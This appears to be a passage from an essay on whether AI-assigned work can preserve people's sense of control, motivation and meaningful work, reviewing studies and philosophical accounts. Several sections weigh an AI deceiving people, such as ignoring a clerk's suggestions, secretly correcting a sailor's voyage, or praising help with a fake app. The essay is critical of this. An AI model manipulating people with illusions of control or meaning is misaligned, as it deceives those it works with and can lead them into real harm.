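Clark and Wohl wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues refuted a straw man, since Langer thought that competition, familiarity and involvement, as well as choice, could produce the illusion of control. They also describe cases that don't involve picking a ticket. Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels. The machine determines the result when the reels start to spin, but gamblers who press the button and win can feel strongly that they caused the win. In one experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed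 air enriched with carbon dioxide, which tends to bring on anxiety. Those who believed they could reduce the gas with a dial panicked less, although the dial did nothing.

In both cases, somebody built a control that didn't work and let people think it did. This seems to separate the feeling of control from actual control much more reliably than letting people pick their own lottery numbers.

### Why choosing can motivate people anyway

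People can like choosing even when they know it won't improve their luck. *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes* (Patall, Cooper and Robinson, 2008) combined 41 studies of children and adults. People who had a choice showed more intrinsic motivation, meaning they wanted to do the task for its own sake. They also put in more effort, performed better and felt more competent. The average effect on motivation was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations.

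Choices that didn't affect the substance of a task, such as letting a pupil pick the colour of the pen, motivated people more than choices between tasks or between versions of a task. Making two to four choices in a row also motivated them more than making one.

A choice can be trivial for the task and still matter a little to the person. A pupil who likes green gets something out of choosing a green pen, even though the sums are the same. Such choices look useful to anyone who wants to motivate people without giving anything up. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Klusowski and colleagues, in which people tasted a chocolate from a row that all looked the same, and those who had picked their own enjoyed it no more than those who hadn't. But the people picking couldn't tell the chocolates apart, so they had no way to get one they preferred.

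The usual explanation for the benefits of choice is self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people do well when they satisfy three basic psychological needs: autonomy (experiencing one's actions as voluntary), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Autonomy in this sense is a feeling, which is much less than governing one's own life, and the sailor on the secret voyage presumably has plenty of it.

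The theory also explains why rewards can reduce motivation. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) combined 128 studies and found that people rewarded for completing a task were 0.36 standard deviations less inclined to continue it in their free time. Praise had the opposite effect. Supporters of the theory say that an expected reward can make people feel controlled, while praise tells them that they are good at something. This should worry the clerk less than the mathematician, because few people unpack boxes for fun, so wages can't reduce their enjoyment much. If an AI started paying the mathematician for each lemma she proved, she might enjoy mathematics less.

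### What people pay to decide for themselves

People who say they value making their own decisions may value the choice itself, or they may only expect to decide better than anyone else would. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) presents a way to separate these motives.

In the first part of one experiment, a person could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to someone else. Either choice led to a gamble with some chance of a good payoff. The researchers found the point at which the person was indifferent between keeping the right and handing it over. In the second part, the same person put a cash value on the same gambles, now presented as lotteries in which nobody made a decision.

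Suppose a woman is indifferent between deciding for herself, which gives her a gamble she values at $10, and letting someone else decide, which gives her a gamble she values at $12. She would give up $2 to keep the right to decide, so she must value that right at $2. A large majority of the subjects put a positive value on the right to decide. The average value was about 17% of what the gamble was worth to them.

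This is better evidence than a survey because people gave up money, but it doesn't show why they did. They may have wanted to carry out their own plan, or they may have disliked being subject to another person's decision. If the second reason is right, people might pay less to keep a decision from a machine than from a boss. The experiment also gave people real decision rights, so it doesn't show that anyone would pay just to feel that they were deciding.

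### Plants and film nights

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. Langer and Judith Rodin ran a much longer one, published in 1976, with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents they were responsible for their own lives, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. Each resident could choose a plant to look after and pick which of two nights to see a film. On the other floor, the administrator said it was the staff's job to make residents happy. Those residents also got plants, but nurses watered them, and the staff chose which night each resident would see the film.

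Three weeks later, nurses rated 93% of the residents in the responsibility group as having improved overall and 71% of the comparison group as having declined.

Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months. Seven of the 47 people in the responsibility group (15%) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other group (30%). Their 1977 paper reported the difference as clearly significant, and the result became famous. They then published an erratum correcting the test statistic, which made the difference only marginally significant. A standard test on these counts gives a probability of about 9% that a gap this large would arise by chance if the talk and the plants had no effect.

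The study also has a design flaw that no erratum could fix. The researchers assigned whole floors, not individual residents, so any other difference between the two floors could have affected the result. If one floor had a better head nurse, for example, its residents might have lived longer whichever treatment they received. It is also hard to know which part of the treatment mattered, because the residents got real choices, small choices and an encouraging talk all at once.

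Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment at about the same time, in which students visited people in a retirement home. Residents who could decide when the visits happened and how long they lasted did better than those whose visitors turned up at random, but so did residents who merely knew when to expect a visit. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later found that both of these groups had declined sharply after the visits stopped, while the others had not. The samples were small, so this may not be a general rule. Still, an AI that gave someone more control for a year and then took it back might leave her worse off than if it had never offered. (Larger studies have followed workers with little say over their jobs, and those bear on health more directly.)

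### Working with AI, and for it

In four experiments with more than 3,500 people, Suqing Wu and colleagues had some participants use generative AI for a task, such as drafting an email or a performance review, and then do a different task without it. According to the researchers' own summary, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research* (2025), the AI improved the work but lowered people's sense of control. Their sense of control returned when they went on to work alone, but their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. Motivation and boredom stayed about the same among people who worked without AI throughout.

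People felt more in control and less interested at the same time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a sense of control is all that keeps people motivated. Wu and colleagues suggest that the AI had taken over the most demanding parts of the first task, which made the next one seem dull by comparison. If they are right, a designer who restored people's sense of control would solve only part of the problem.

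How the person and the AI divide the work also matters. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative piece. In one, the AI came up with the ideas, outlined, drafted and edited, and the person mainly approved or rejected the results, much like the people in the flight simulator who only had to press the button. This arrangement took about as long as the other two, but the writers were less satisfied and the writing was worse.

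In these studies people already had a task, and the AI helped with it. Fewer experiments have had an AI decide what people should do, and their results are less negative. In a 2023 study by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues, an AI model did some items in a task itself and passed others to people, depending on who was likely to do them better. The 196 participants did better and were more satisfied when the AI delegated this way, whether or not they knew about it. This was apparently because they felt more capable. In 2015 Matthew Gombolay and colleagues reported that people working in a team with a robot preferred to let the robot decide who did what. They seemed to care more about being in an efficient team than about running it.

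These results make sense if people need to feel competent as well as autonomous. They also fit the research case rather well. An AI that gives the mathematician problems she can just about solve may leave her feeling more capable than she would if she chose her own and got stuck. But an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence about a whole career, and the participants weren't giving up a say in something they cared about.

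In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the needs more directly. A chatbot called Chati asked people for help with a messaging app it claimed to be developing. It told some that helping was completely optional and told others to let it know when they were ready to help. It also explained to some people why it was asking each question and how it would use the answer, while it just thanked the rest. A control group of 36 people did not help.

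The 295 people in the final sample rated their feelings before and after. Positive feelings rose by an average of 0.18 points among those who had a choice about helping, but fell by 0.20 among those who had none and by 0.33 in the control group. They also rose by 0.17 among people who heard how their answers would be useful and fell by 0.18 among those who didn't. Loneliness fell more among the helpers as a whole than in the control group, but helping raised positive feelings only when it came with a choice or a sense of being useful. A friendly chat about music and films beforehand, meant to make people feel connected to the bot, didn't improve the results.

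The comparison between free and required help isn't entirely fair, because the researchers left out 93 people who declined to help. Presumably most of them had been told they could decline, so the people left in the group with a choice would be the keener ones. The other result may be more unsettling, because the app seems to have been a cover story. If so, people felt better because a chatbot had described in detail how useful they were to a project that didn't exist.

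### What an AI could offer

An AI that knew all this could let people make decisions that matter. In the shop case, it could tell the clerk what has to be ready by ten o'clock and let her decide how to do it. In the research case, it could describe several open problems and let the mathematician pick one, or turn them all down for one of her own. This approach has the most consistent evidence. People in the simulator felt most responsible when they chose the heading, and the subjects of Bartling and colleagues gave up money to keep real decisions. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* also describes research in which employees were more satisfied with their work when they took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results. The clerk who felt that he almost ran Andon Market did make many of the decisions there. The drawback for the AI is that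 people will sometimes choose badly.

The AI could more easily offer trivial choices, such as letting the clerk choose the music or asking the mathematician what to name the lemma. Going by the studies that Patall and colleagues combined, this might make the work a little more pleasant, at least for a while. They found larger effects in children than in adults, and when no reward followed, so a paid clerk may benefit less than a pupil. The benefit also seems unlikely to last if the clerk is asked only about the music for years, though few of these experiments ran long enough to tell.

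An AI could also give people a false feeling of control. It could ask the clerk for suggestions and ignore them, or let the sailor believe that he had found his own way through a storm. The panic patients' dial and Chati's imaginary app suggest that this can work for an hour or so, but no experiment here followed people for months, or after they learned the truth. The deception would also be harder to keep up over a year, since the sailor would have many chances to notice that the boat never went wrong.

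People also act on what they believe about their own control. Langer's office workers turned down better odds, and gamblers who overestimate their influence over a machine can lose a lot of money. Whether a perfect illusion of control would be good enough for the sailor is a separate question, but his would stop being perfect once he left the boat. After a year of secret corrections, he might think he is a good navigator and take his children out in a friend's boat that has no AI to correct his mistakes.

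## What makes work meaningful

People who look for meaningful work want more than a say over how they do it, since a person can feel entirely in control of a job and still think it is a waste of time. Mortimer's *What Makes Work Meaningful?* cites a 2018 study in which American workers said they would give up, on average, as much as 23% of their future earnings for work that was always meaningful. The true figure may well be lower, because the respondents did not have to give up any money.

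Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of work lies in how the worker feels, in the kind of job it is, or in some combination of the two. The answer matters when an AI assigns the work, because it could probably change how people feel about a job more easily than it could change the job.

### Work that feels meaningful

Most psychologists and management researchers count work as meaningful if the worker finds it meaningful, and they measure this by asking workers. A tax accountant and a professional surfer might each find the other's work empty, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that either is wrong.

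Althorpe, in *What is Meaningful Work?*, argues that work is not meaningful just because the worker feels it is. One of his examples is a picker in an Amazon warehouse, who spends a whole shift picking up items, scanning them and putting them in bins. Another is an office worker who draws mind maps that nobody will look at. This example comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote about "bullshit jobs", which seem pointless even to the people doing them. Althorpe compares both workers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to roll a boulder up a mountain for ever, and whose task would still be meaningless if he came to love it.

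People can come to find such jobs meaningful for reasons that have little to do with the work. Firms encourage the feeling because it raises productivity and reduces absence. Amazon, for example, calls its warehouse staff "team members" and puts cheerful slogans on the walls. A worker may also be comparing the job with being unemployed and worrying about rent, or trying to convince herself that the job matters so she can get through the day. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting their wants to what is available.

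An example from Mortimer suggests that work can feel meaningful without being meaningful. A worker looking for meaningful work is offered a job of mindless, purposeless drudgery, along with a pill that will make it feel extremely meaningful. She could reasonably turn it down for a job that she expects to feel less meaningful. A picker who loves her job might object to philosophers telling her it is meaningless, but this example is harder to dismiss because it appeals to what the worker herself would choose.

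Interviews with workers provide similar evidence. Zookeepers who find their work deeply meaningful explain this by talking about conservation, not just their feelings. If they learned that their zoo was harming conservation, they would presumably decide that they had been wrong about their work. Their sense of meaning seems to be partly a belief about the world, which can be false. An AI manager might be good at producing such false beliefs, as the chatbot did when it cheered people up by praising their help with an app that probably didn't exist.

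### Work with the right features

Political philosophers usually define meaningful work by the features of the job. In 1987, Richard Arneson described it as interesting work that requires intelligence and initiative, and that gives the worker freedom over how to do it and a vote in how the firm is run. Schwartz and Roessler, who worried about the effect of routine jobs on autonomy, also focus on the features of the job.

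This explains what is wrong with the picker's job, but not what is wrong with drawing mind maps. The maps might take great skill, and the office worker might have complete freedom in designing them. Althorpe concludes that meaningful work must also contribute something to other people.

Someone who thinks complexity is enough to make work meaningful could answer that drawing useless maps isn't really work, so the question of whether it is meaningful work doesn't arise. Althorpe agrees that work has to be useful to somebody, but thinks this counts against the complexity view. A mechanic who repairs customers' cars and a hobbyist who tinkers with old engines at weekends both do something complex. If complexity is all that matters, their activities are meaningful in the same way, and it makes no difference that the mechanic's repairs help other people.

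He defines work as activity that contributes to the needs or wants of "unassociated others", which roughly means people other than one's family and friends. Someone who builds a ship in a bottle for a grandchild is not working, but an unpaid hospital volunteer is. A contribution has to help people with their own plans for their lives. If a gambler loses his wages at a casino and later regrets it in light of his own plans, the casino has contributed nothing to him.

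Nearly all work contributes something to someone, though, so contribution alone can't distinguish meaningful work. Althorpe therefore requires that workers be involved in the contribution, by dealing with questions such as what to make and who will benefit. He quotes a steelworker who had once worked for a trucker and got a "tiny satisfaction" from seeing a truck leave full. In the steel mill, the man never saw where anything went. A lawyer or data analyst at a large bank may have the same problem, even if the job is interesting. Althorpe suggests giving employees of such firms a share in strategic decisions, which he thinks would do more good than managers simply telling them what the firm contributes. This goes further than Vredenburgh's argument that workers should be able to find out what their tasks are for.

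For Althorpe, meaningful work is complex, involves the worker in what it does for others, and feels meaningful to her. This standard is high enough to exclude someone who harvests food by hand if her work is too repetitive, even if she can see whom she is feeding and is proud of it. Althorpe accepts this, and says that such work may still be very meaningful from society's point of view. Excluding repetitive work is the least convincing part of his account. The picker's job seems so bleak partly because it is both dull and remote from the customer, and it is less obvious that dullness alone makes a job meaningless.

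### Feeling and value together

The philosopher Susan Wolf proposed that meaning in life arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", provided the person can do something about it (quoted in Scripter, 2026, *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*). Andrea Veltman applied this to work, arguing that the worker needs to be engaged in the job and the job has to offer at least one real good, such as a chance to develop skills or a connection with the worker's community.

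Mortimer thinks work can have both parts and still not be meaningful. Anne works for a charity that sends food and medicine to a distant country, and she finds the work very meaningful. An audit then shows that another group has been taking the donations to a neighbouring country, where people are at least as needy. Anne loved her work, and it did as much good as she thought. She may not mind if she wanted to help poor people anywhere, but if she cared about the first country in particular, perhaps because she has family there, she may feel that her work was never meaningful. Mortimer concludes that a worker must value the work for what actually makes it valuable.

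Mortimer's own account relies on commitments. Suppose a woman can work for a disability rights group or for a charity that provides mosquito nets. Both jobs are interesting and give her plenty of independence, and neither is morally better. She commits herself to disability rights and takes that job. Mortimer argues that her commitment makes this job meaningful to her in a way that the other is not, although nothing about either job has changed. He takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang the idea that people can create reasons for themselves by putting their will behind something, much as they do when they make a promise. On this account, meaningful work is "made, not found", because work is meaningful when a person has a reason of this kind to do it.

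On this view, meaningful work may not be good for the worker. Some of the zookeepers said their devotion to the job had damaged their family relationships. Meaningful work can also be the wrong choice if it is unethical or the person is badly suited to it.

Mortimer also points out that people care who does the valuable thing. Many mathematicians want a theorem proved and also want to prove it themselves. People long disputed whether Newton or Leibniz had discovered calculus, although the world had calculus either way.

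But commitments seem to make work meaningful too easily. Mortimer allows that a person can be committed to a place. If so, a warehouse picker determined to stay in her home town would have meaningful work as long as the warehouse was in that town. Her commitment gives her a good reason to take the job, but it doesn't seem to give the job any meaning. Scripter has the opposite worry, that people can't always commit themselves when they want to. Someone who has lost a career may see that another one is worthwhile and still be unable to care about it.

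Althorpe's account is more useful for identifying what a job lacks, while Mortimer's better explains why a particular person would be upset to lose their job.

### The goods of work

One can list what people get from work without deciding which parts make it meaningful. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four goods: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. Excellence means getting good at something and producing good results. Community means doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms. Justice Everywhere's *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)* describes recognition as the respect of friends, acquaintances and even strangers.

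A job can provide some sources of meaning without others. A gravedigger makes an important contribution but may work alone and get little respect. Some bankers before the 2008 crash had skill, colleagues and status, but their work was useless or harmful.

Gheaus and Herzog tie these goods to work because most people have to spend so much time working that they have little left for finding them anywhere else. That reason would disappear if people no longer needed jobs. *Good Work* criticizes the list for underrating contribution, arguing that people usually want the other goods from work only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, the post-instrumental condition would be a serious problem, because people could still find excellence, community and recognition in a rowing club, for example, but they couldn't contribute to others who need nothing.

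### Three ways AI changes a job

Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, ask how AI affects jobs that people already have. They combine two older models of good work into five dimensions:

- **Task integrity:** doing a whole piece of work instead of fragments.
- **Skill cultivation and use:** learning and using a range of abilities.
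- **Task significance:** seeing that the work benefits other people.
- **Autonomy:** having freedom in how to do the work, without intrusive monitoring.
- **Belongingness:** feeling connected to a group.

They then describe three paths for bringing AI into a workplace. It can replace some of a person's tasks, as when a maths app does part of the teaching and the teacher spends more time coaching individual pupils. It can create new work in "tending the machine". They divide this into managing the machine, which is varied and skilled work such as explaining the AI's results to colleagues, and minding the machine, which includes repetitive jobs such as labelling data. Lastly, AI can amplify a person's skills. For example, a system called Corti analyses emergency calls and suggests to the operator how serious each one is.

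Their predictions, with the first two dimensions combined, are roughly these:

| Path | Whole tasks and skills | Significance | Autonomy | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing simple tasks | Same or better | Little change | Better if it frees time for more valuable work | Worse if the tasks involved other people |
| Replacing complex tasks | Worse, unless equally demanding work follows | Worse, unless equally important work follows | Worse if the person liked the tasks | Worse if the tasks involved other people |
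| Managing the machine | Better | Mixed | Better if the person controls how to do it | Better |
| Minding the machine | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Amplifying skills | Same or better | Better | Better, unless the AI also monitors the person | Possibly better |

Bankins and Formosa collected no new data, but some of their examples come from research. In one, metro drivers moved to supervisory work with wider responsibilities after driverless trains replaced them. The drivers found this work less significant overall because passengers' safety no longer depended directly on them.

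How meaningful work is after AI takes over a task depends largely on what people do instead. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins, which scientists used to determine through a lot of laboratory work. One biologist may be delighted to get on with looking for a drug, but another who spent years mastering the laboratory methods may have lost the best part of the job. Bankins and Formosa also expect an unfair division, in which well-paid workers get AI that amplifies their skills and low-paid workers are left to mind the machines.

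### When the AI hands out the work

None of these paths describes an AI that assigns tasks to people, but such an AI can also be seen as replacing tasks, since it takes over choosing and planning the work. In the shop case, this leaves the clerk to handle the boxes. An AI without a body is more likely to take over the interesting decisions in a shop and leave the drudgery to humans, which is the opposite of what people often hope AI will do.

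The AI system could still improve the clerk's job by doing the paperwork that shop staff tend to dislike, such as stock records and emails to suppliers. It could also pass on customers' comments on a window display she arranged. Bankins and Formosa suggest that work seems more significant to people when they hear from those who benefit from it.

Matching tasks to skills might also help, as it did in Hemmer's experiment. Over months, though, this could backfire. If a clerk is the fastest at sticking on price labels, an efficient manager will give her that job every day, and she will never learn to do anything else. A good match would have to account for what she wants to learn.

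By Althorpe's standard, the clerk's work starts with one advantage over the picker's, because she meets the people who buy what she unpacks. Her work mainly lacks complexity, which is another reason to give her whole jobs instead of separate steps.

The mathematician in the research case has the opposite problem. Her work is as complex as anyone could want, but she resembles the analyst in the large bank, because the AI has taken over the question of why this lemma matters more than another. An explanation from the AI would help a little. Althorpe would want her to take part in the choice. On Mortimer's account, it also matters whether the lemma belongs to something she has committed herself to. An AI that matched problems only to her abilities might keep her busy for years in a branch of mathematics that she doesn't care about. (Whether her proof is much of an achievement if a machine could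 have found it sooner is a separate question.)

By Althorpe's definition, the sailor is not working, because the clinic already has enough medicine. In the open version of the challenge case, that is not a criticism of him. His sailing is a demanding hobby that can give him excellence, and community too if he sails with a crew.

In the secret version, the sailor is worse off than Anne, whose medicine at least reached people who needed it. He may think his year was the most meaningful of his life. If the feeling were enough, he would be right, but on the other accounts he is mistaken, and the AI caused the mistake. Mortimer argues that organizations have a duty not to undermine people's commitments, and suggests that hiding the true nature of people's work, as the AI did with the sailor, is one way to undermine them.

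### What workers say about their tasks

AI might take over the parts of jobs that people like most. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks from 22 occupations. The workers rated tasks they knew well on 33 questions, such as whether the task seemed pointless, needed new ideas or made them happy.

To cover more of the economy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They then used a patent-based index to estimate which tasks were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could plausibly do them or speed them up a lot. Among tasks done mainly on a computer, they compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones.

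The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first sketch of a layout, scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do them. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student, scored higher for awareness of other people's emotions, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection.

The main comparison therefore relies on a language model's estimates of what makes people happy. When the researchers used only the human ratings, six of the seven differences remained, including those for happiness and freedom, but the one for creativity did not. Some of the differences may also be small, since the researchers counted any difference of at least a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The workers came from Prolific, a study recruitment website whose users tend to be comfortable with technology. Exposure to AI also does not necessarily mean loss,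 since an art director might use the AI's sketches to try out more ideas, or might spend all day tidying them.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked which tasks people would like to hand over to AI. They also report 202 workers and 171 tasks, so the two papers apparently use the same survey and should not count as independent evidence. The workers gave 620 ratings, about three each. They said how much they agreed with five statements, including "The task feels pointless" and "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change".

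People were keener to hand over tasks that seemed more pointless. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless a task seemed, their desire for AI to do it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks. How pointless tasks seemed varied even within a single job. For example, one nurse saw a clear purpose in ordering and interpreting tests, but less in recording patients' vital signs.

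Ghia and colleagues point out that a task can seem pointless and still be necessary, as taking vital signs is. Processing loan applications was among the tasks that seemed most pointless, but it matters a great deal to borrowers. If Althorpe is right, some of these tasks might feel different to workers who could see whom they helped, so reorganizing the work is an alternative to automating it.

Both papers measured human involvement with a scale that Yijia Shao and colleagues introduced in 2025. It runs from tasks led by the AI, through equal partnership, to tasks led by the person. According to Ranjit and colleagues' summary of that earlier study, workers were comfortable with AI handling tasks that are mainly about information, but preferred to concentrate on interpersonal and organizational work themselves. In the two later papers, the scale measures how much of the worker's collaboration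 would be *needed* to do the task well. The answers therefore mix what people want with what they think AI can't yet do, and their views of what AI can't do go out of date quickly.

Together, these surveys suggest that workers want AI to do their pointless tasks, but AI may be at least as likely to affect the tasks they enjoy. The surveys don't cover people like the clerk, whose work is mostly physical, and none of the questions reported here were about an AI that assigns tasks. Such an AI could ask each worker which tasks to take away, which an employer buying the same software for everyone rarely does.

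### Looking for meaning elsewhere

Mark Coeckelbergh, Max Tegmark and other writers on AI suggest that if AI takes over work people enjoy, they might find the same goods in families, sports, clubs or volunteering. The philosopher John Danaher goes further. He thinks paid work is mostly bad for people because of its hierarchies and lack of freedom, so they could find better sources of meaning without it. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work is a source of meaning largely because people spend so much of their lives doing it, so in a society without jobs they would find meaning in whatever they did instead.

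Scripter accepts that work and meaning need not go together, but argues that this is little comfort to people who live through the transition. They would lose their jobs in a society that still revolved around jobs, where people out of work can lose their standing as well as their income. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who studied "deaths of despair" in the United States and argued that the loss of working-class jobs destroyed marriages and communities, which drove people to despair more than the loss of money did.

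Scripter also argues that people build their identities over many years. Suppose that self-driving lorries replace truckers almost at once. A trucker who loves life on the road may agree that music is a wonderful source of meaning but find none in it himself, because he has no training and doesn't care about it. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. He calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". The trucker suffers both, since he loses his job overnight and there are no other trucking jobs. A basic income would pay his rent but wouldn't give him a new identity.

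Scripter's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of hobbies settles the matter, but it is weaker as a forecast. Scripter claims only that some people will lose something they can't replace, and relies mostly on theories of identity and examples such as a newspaper report on creative workers in their fifties. This evidence can't show how many people recover or how long they take. Research on unemployed people is more informative. The argument also applies mainly to people who are attached to their work. A student with a summer job in a warehouse would lose very little, and children who grow up without jobs may have nothing to mourn.

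The two sides define work somewhat differently. Scripter means paid employment, while Althorpe includes unpaid work that helps strangers. If a nurse loses her job and volunteers at a hospice, she is unemployed by Scripter's definition but still working by Althorpe's. She keeps much of what mattered to her about her job as long as the hospice needs volunteers.

Work that an AI sets aside for people might also help during a transition. The mathematician could have lost her career once AI could solve her problems faster. In the research case she remains a mathematician, which may do more for her than a basic income and hobbies. If she knows what the AI can do and helps choose the problems, she also keeps most of what Althorpe and Mortimer think makes work meaningful. The same arrangement would help a truck driver much less, because he would probably notice if an AI had him drive an empty truck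 across the country.

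## Achievement when a machine could do the job better

An achievement is, roughly, a result that a person brings about through her own effort and skill, such as finishing a marathon as opposed to winning a raffle. Many philosophers think that achievements make a life go better and a job more meaningful, but AI can now produce some of the same results sooner and better. In 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired three years later, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. He still had his 18 world titles, so it isn't obvious what he lost when AI surpassed him.

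### What counts as an achievement

Much of this debate draws on the philosopher Gwen Bradford's analysis of achievement. She requires that the activity be difficult and that the person cause the result competently, which rules out flukes. Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that Bradford does not require the result to be valuable, so building a house of cards can be an achievement if it is hard enough. Scripter imagines a healer who cures any illness with a tap of her finger. She may do more good than any doctor alive, but her cures aren't achievements by Bradford's test because they take no effort.

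Effort is an imperfect guide, though. A beginner probably struggles more to finish a marathon than a professional does, and Mozart may have written an opera with less trouble than a lesser composer would have had. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, use these examples in arguing for a broader test. They say that how great an achievement is depends on:

1. how valuable the result is (it can be neutral, like a win at Go, but not bad)
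2. how far the person caused it, other than by luck
3. what she put into it, including years of training as well as effort on the day
4. whether she did it voluntarily

Danaher and Nyholm weigh these factors together rather than requiring each one. Somebody forced to run a marathon at gunpoint would still have achieved something by finishing. They add that the effort must not be arbitrary. A clerk who unpacks a delivery with one hand tied behind her back has not achieved more than her colleagues, and finding an easier way to do a job can be an achievement in itself. This restriction becomes a problem once a machine can do the job, because any human effort might then look arbitrary.

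### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation threatens achievement at work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. When firms automate, machines either replace a worker altogether or leave her to supervise the machine, maintain it or follow its orders.
3. A worker whom a machine replaces loses whatever she could have achieved in that job.
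4. A worker who stays usually does something less valuable than before, puts less into it, and has a weaker causal link to the product.
5. These changes reduce three of the four things that make an achievement great. (Automation affects voluntariness less, since most people already have to work.)
6. So automation tends to open "achievement gaps", where people can no longer achieve through their work what they once could.

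The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Danaher and Nyholm compare maintenance staff to a touring musician's road crew, who matter to the show but don't perform it. Yet repairing a complicated machine can be harder than doing the machine's job by hand. They also point out, correctly, that AlphaGo's designers did not work out its winning moves. But building a program that beat Lee Sedol was surely an achievement, though a different one from beating him at Go.

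Another problem with the argument about people who follow a machine's orders is that a loss to the workers doesn't make what they produce less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm say the work is less valuable because the workers lose the chance to be independent and creative. But a well-built car is just as useful to its owner whether a person or an algorithm designed it.

They consider the objection that automation can make people work harder. An Uber driver no longer has to look for passengers or plan a route, but may drive longer hours for the same money and put more effort into pleasing customers. They reply that some of these burdens are arbitrary, and that driving until midnight because fares are low does not make an ordinary trip a greater achievement.

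Danaher and Nyholm sketch four responses, and see difficulties with each:

- Employers could make up for lost achievement with other goods, such as freedom, training or good company. But someone who staples paper all day may not care how much freedom she has over the stapling.
- Firms could keep a human touch in the product. Machines might make a table and a person carve a design on it, provided that customers want the carving. Work is not charity, so a firm can't add such steps just to give people something to do.
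- People could take more pride in what their team produces. This may ring hollow for anyone whose part in it seems dispensable.
- People could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects, although machines may open gaps there too.

An AI that didn't need to make a profit could ignore the limit on the carving and invent steps for people. The carvers would still achieve something by Bradford's test if the carving was difficult, but less by Danaher and Nyholm's, because nobody wanted the result.

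### Whether anything is missing

Danaher and Nyholm present the achievement gap as the reverse of the "responsibility gap", a familiar problem in the ethics of AI. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, people may feel that someone should take the blame but find nobody they can fairly blame.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard replied that this comparison rests on ambiguities. Praise and blame are ways of responding to people, while an achievement is something people get praise *for*, so a shortage of achievements is not a shortage of responsibility. Also, a true gap would exist only if it seemed right to praise somebody but there was nobody whom it was right to praise. When a machine does all the work, there is nobody to praise, but also no reason to think that anyone deserves it. Tigard compares this to receiving a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend. Gratitude no longer seems called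 for once the recipient learns that the friend's calendar sent it automatically.

Tigard seems right about the comparison, because nobody can demand a hero in the way a victim's family can demand that someone answer for a death. But he accepts that automation may deprive people of chances to achieve things, and this was the more important part of the argument. A furniture maker who can no longer make anything she is proud of has lost something even if no customer wants someone to praise.

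The achievement gap thesis has a weak version, that automation removes some opportunities for achievement, and a strong version, that it leaves fewer of them in total. The strong version depends on the extra premise that automation destroys more opportunities than it creates, and Scripter finds no adequate defence of that premise.

He describes two ways in which automation could create opportunities. In "achievement spread", AI lets more people achieve something that once took rare skill. If it helps a doctor in rural West Virginia detect cancer as well as a specialist in Boston can, she may save patients she would otherwise have lost. The specialist's skill at diagnosis counts for less, but more doctors achieve the purpose of diagnosis. In an "achievement swap", AI takes over one task and frees people for another. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had spared researchers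 much difficult calculation, so they now spend the time designing better models. Cash machines similarly let bank tellers do less counting and give more advice.

Both depend on something difficult being left to do. Scripter admits that if a device let anyone heal by touch, healing might stop being an achievement. The example of the bank tellers is reassuring about cash machines, but less so about a system that also gives good financial advice. Scripter treats the balance of gains and losses as an empirical question. More capable AI makes the strong version more plausible than it was when human work competed mainly with calculators and cash machines.

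Scripter also better describes what happens to people who follow a machine's orders. Warehouse pickers whose scanners plan their routes have lost control over their work, which he calls an autonomy gap. They have not lost much achievement, because choosing a route was never much of one and picking items at that speed is still hard. A manager who mistook the autonomy gap for a lack of achievement might reward the fastest picker and leave the surveillance in place. The clerk in the shop case is in a similar position. Unpacking a delivery was a modest achievement before the AI took charge and is about as modest now, so a badge for the tidiest shelves would not address her complaint.

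### Work that is never finished

Another critic, Parmer, denies that achievement is what makes work meaningful. An achievement has an end. A nurse can finish nursing a patient back to health, but she can't finish caring for people, and a philosopher can finish a book on Kant but not philosophy. Parmer calls an open-ended activity a practice if the people doing it also work out, as they go along, what doing it well involves. On this view, finishing the book is meaningful because it is part of doing philosophy. A philosopher who abandons the book after discovering that its main question was a bad one may still have done good philosophy.

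Parmer also points out an odd consequence of valuing achievement for its own sake. If a machine could do a tedious job whose steps are all fixed in advance, the worker's chance to achieve something by doing the job herself would be a reason not to use the machine. It might be a reason, but it seems a very weak one if she could be doing something better.

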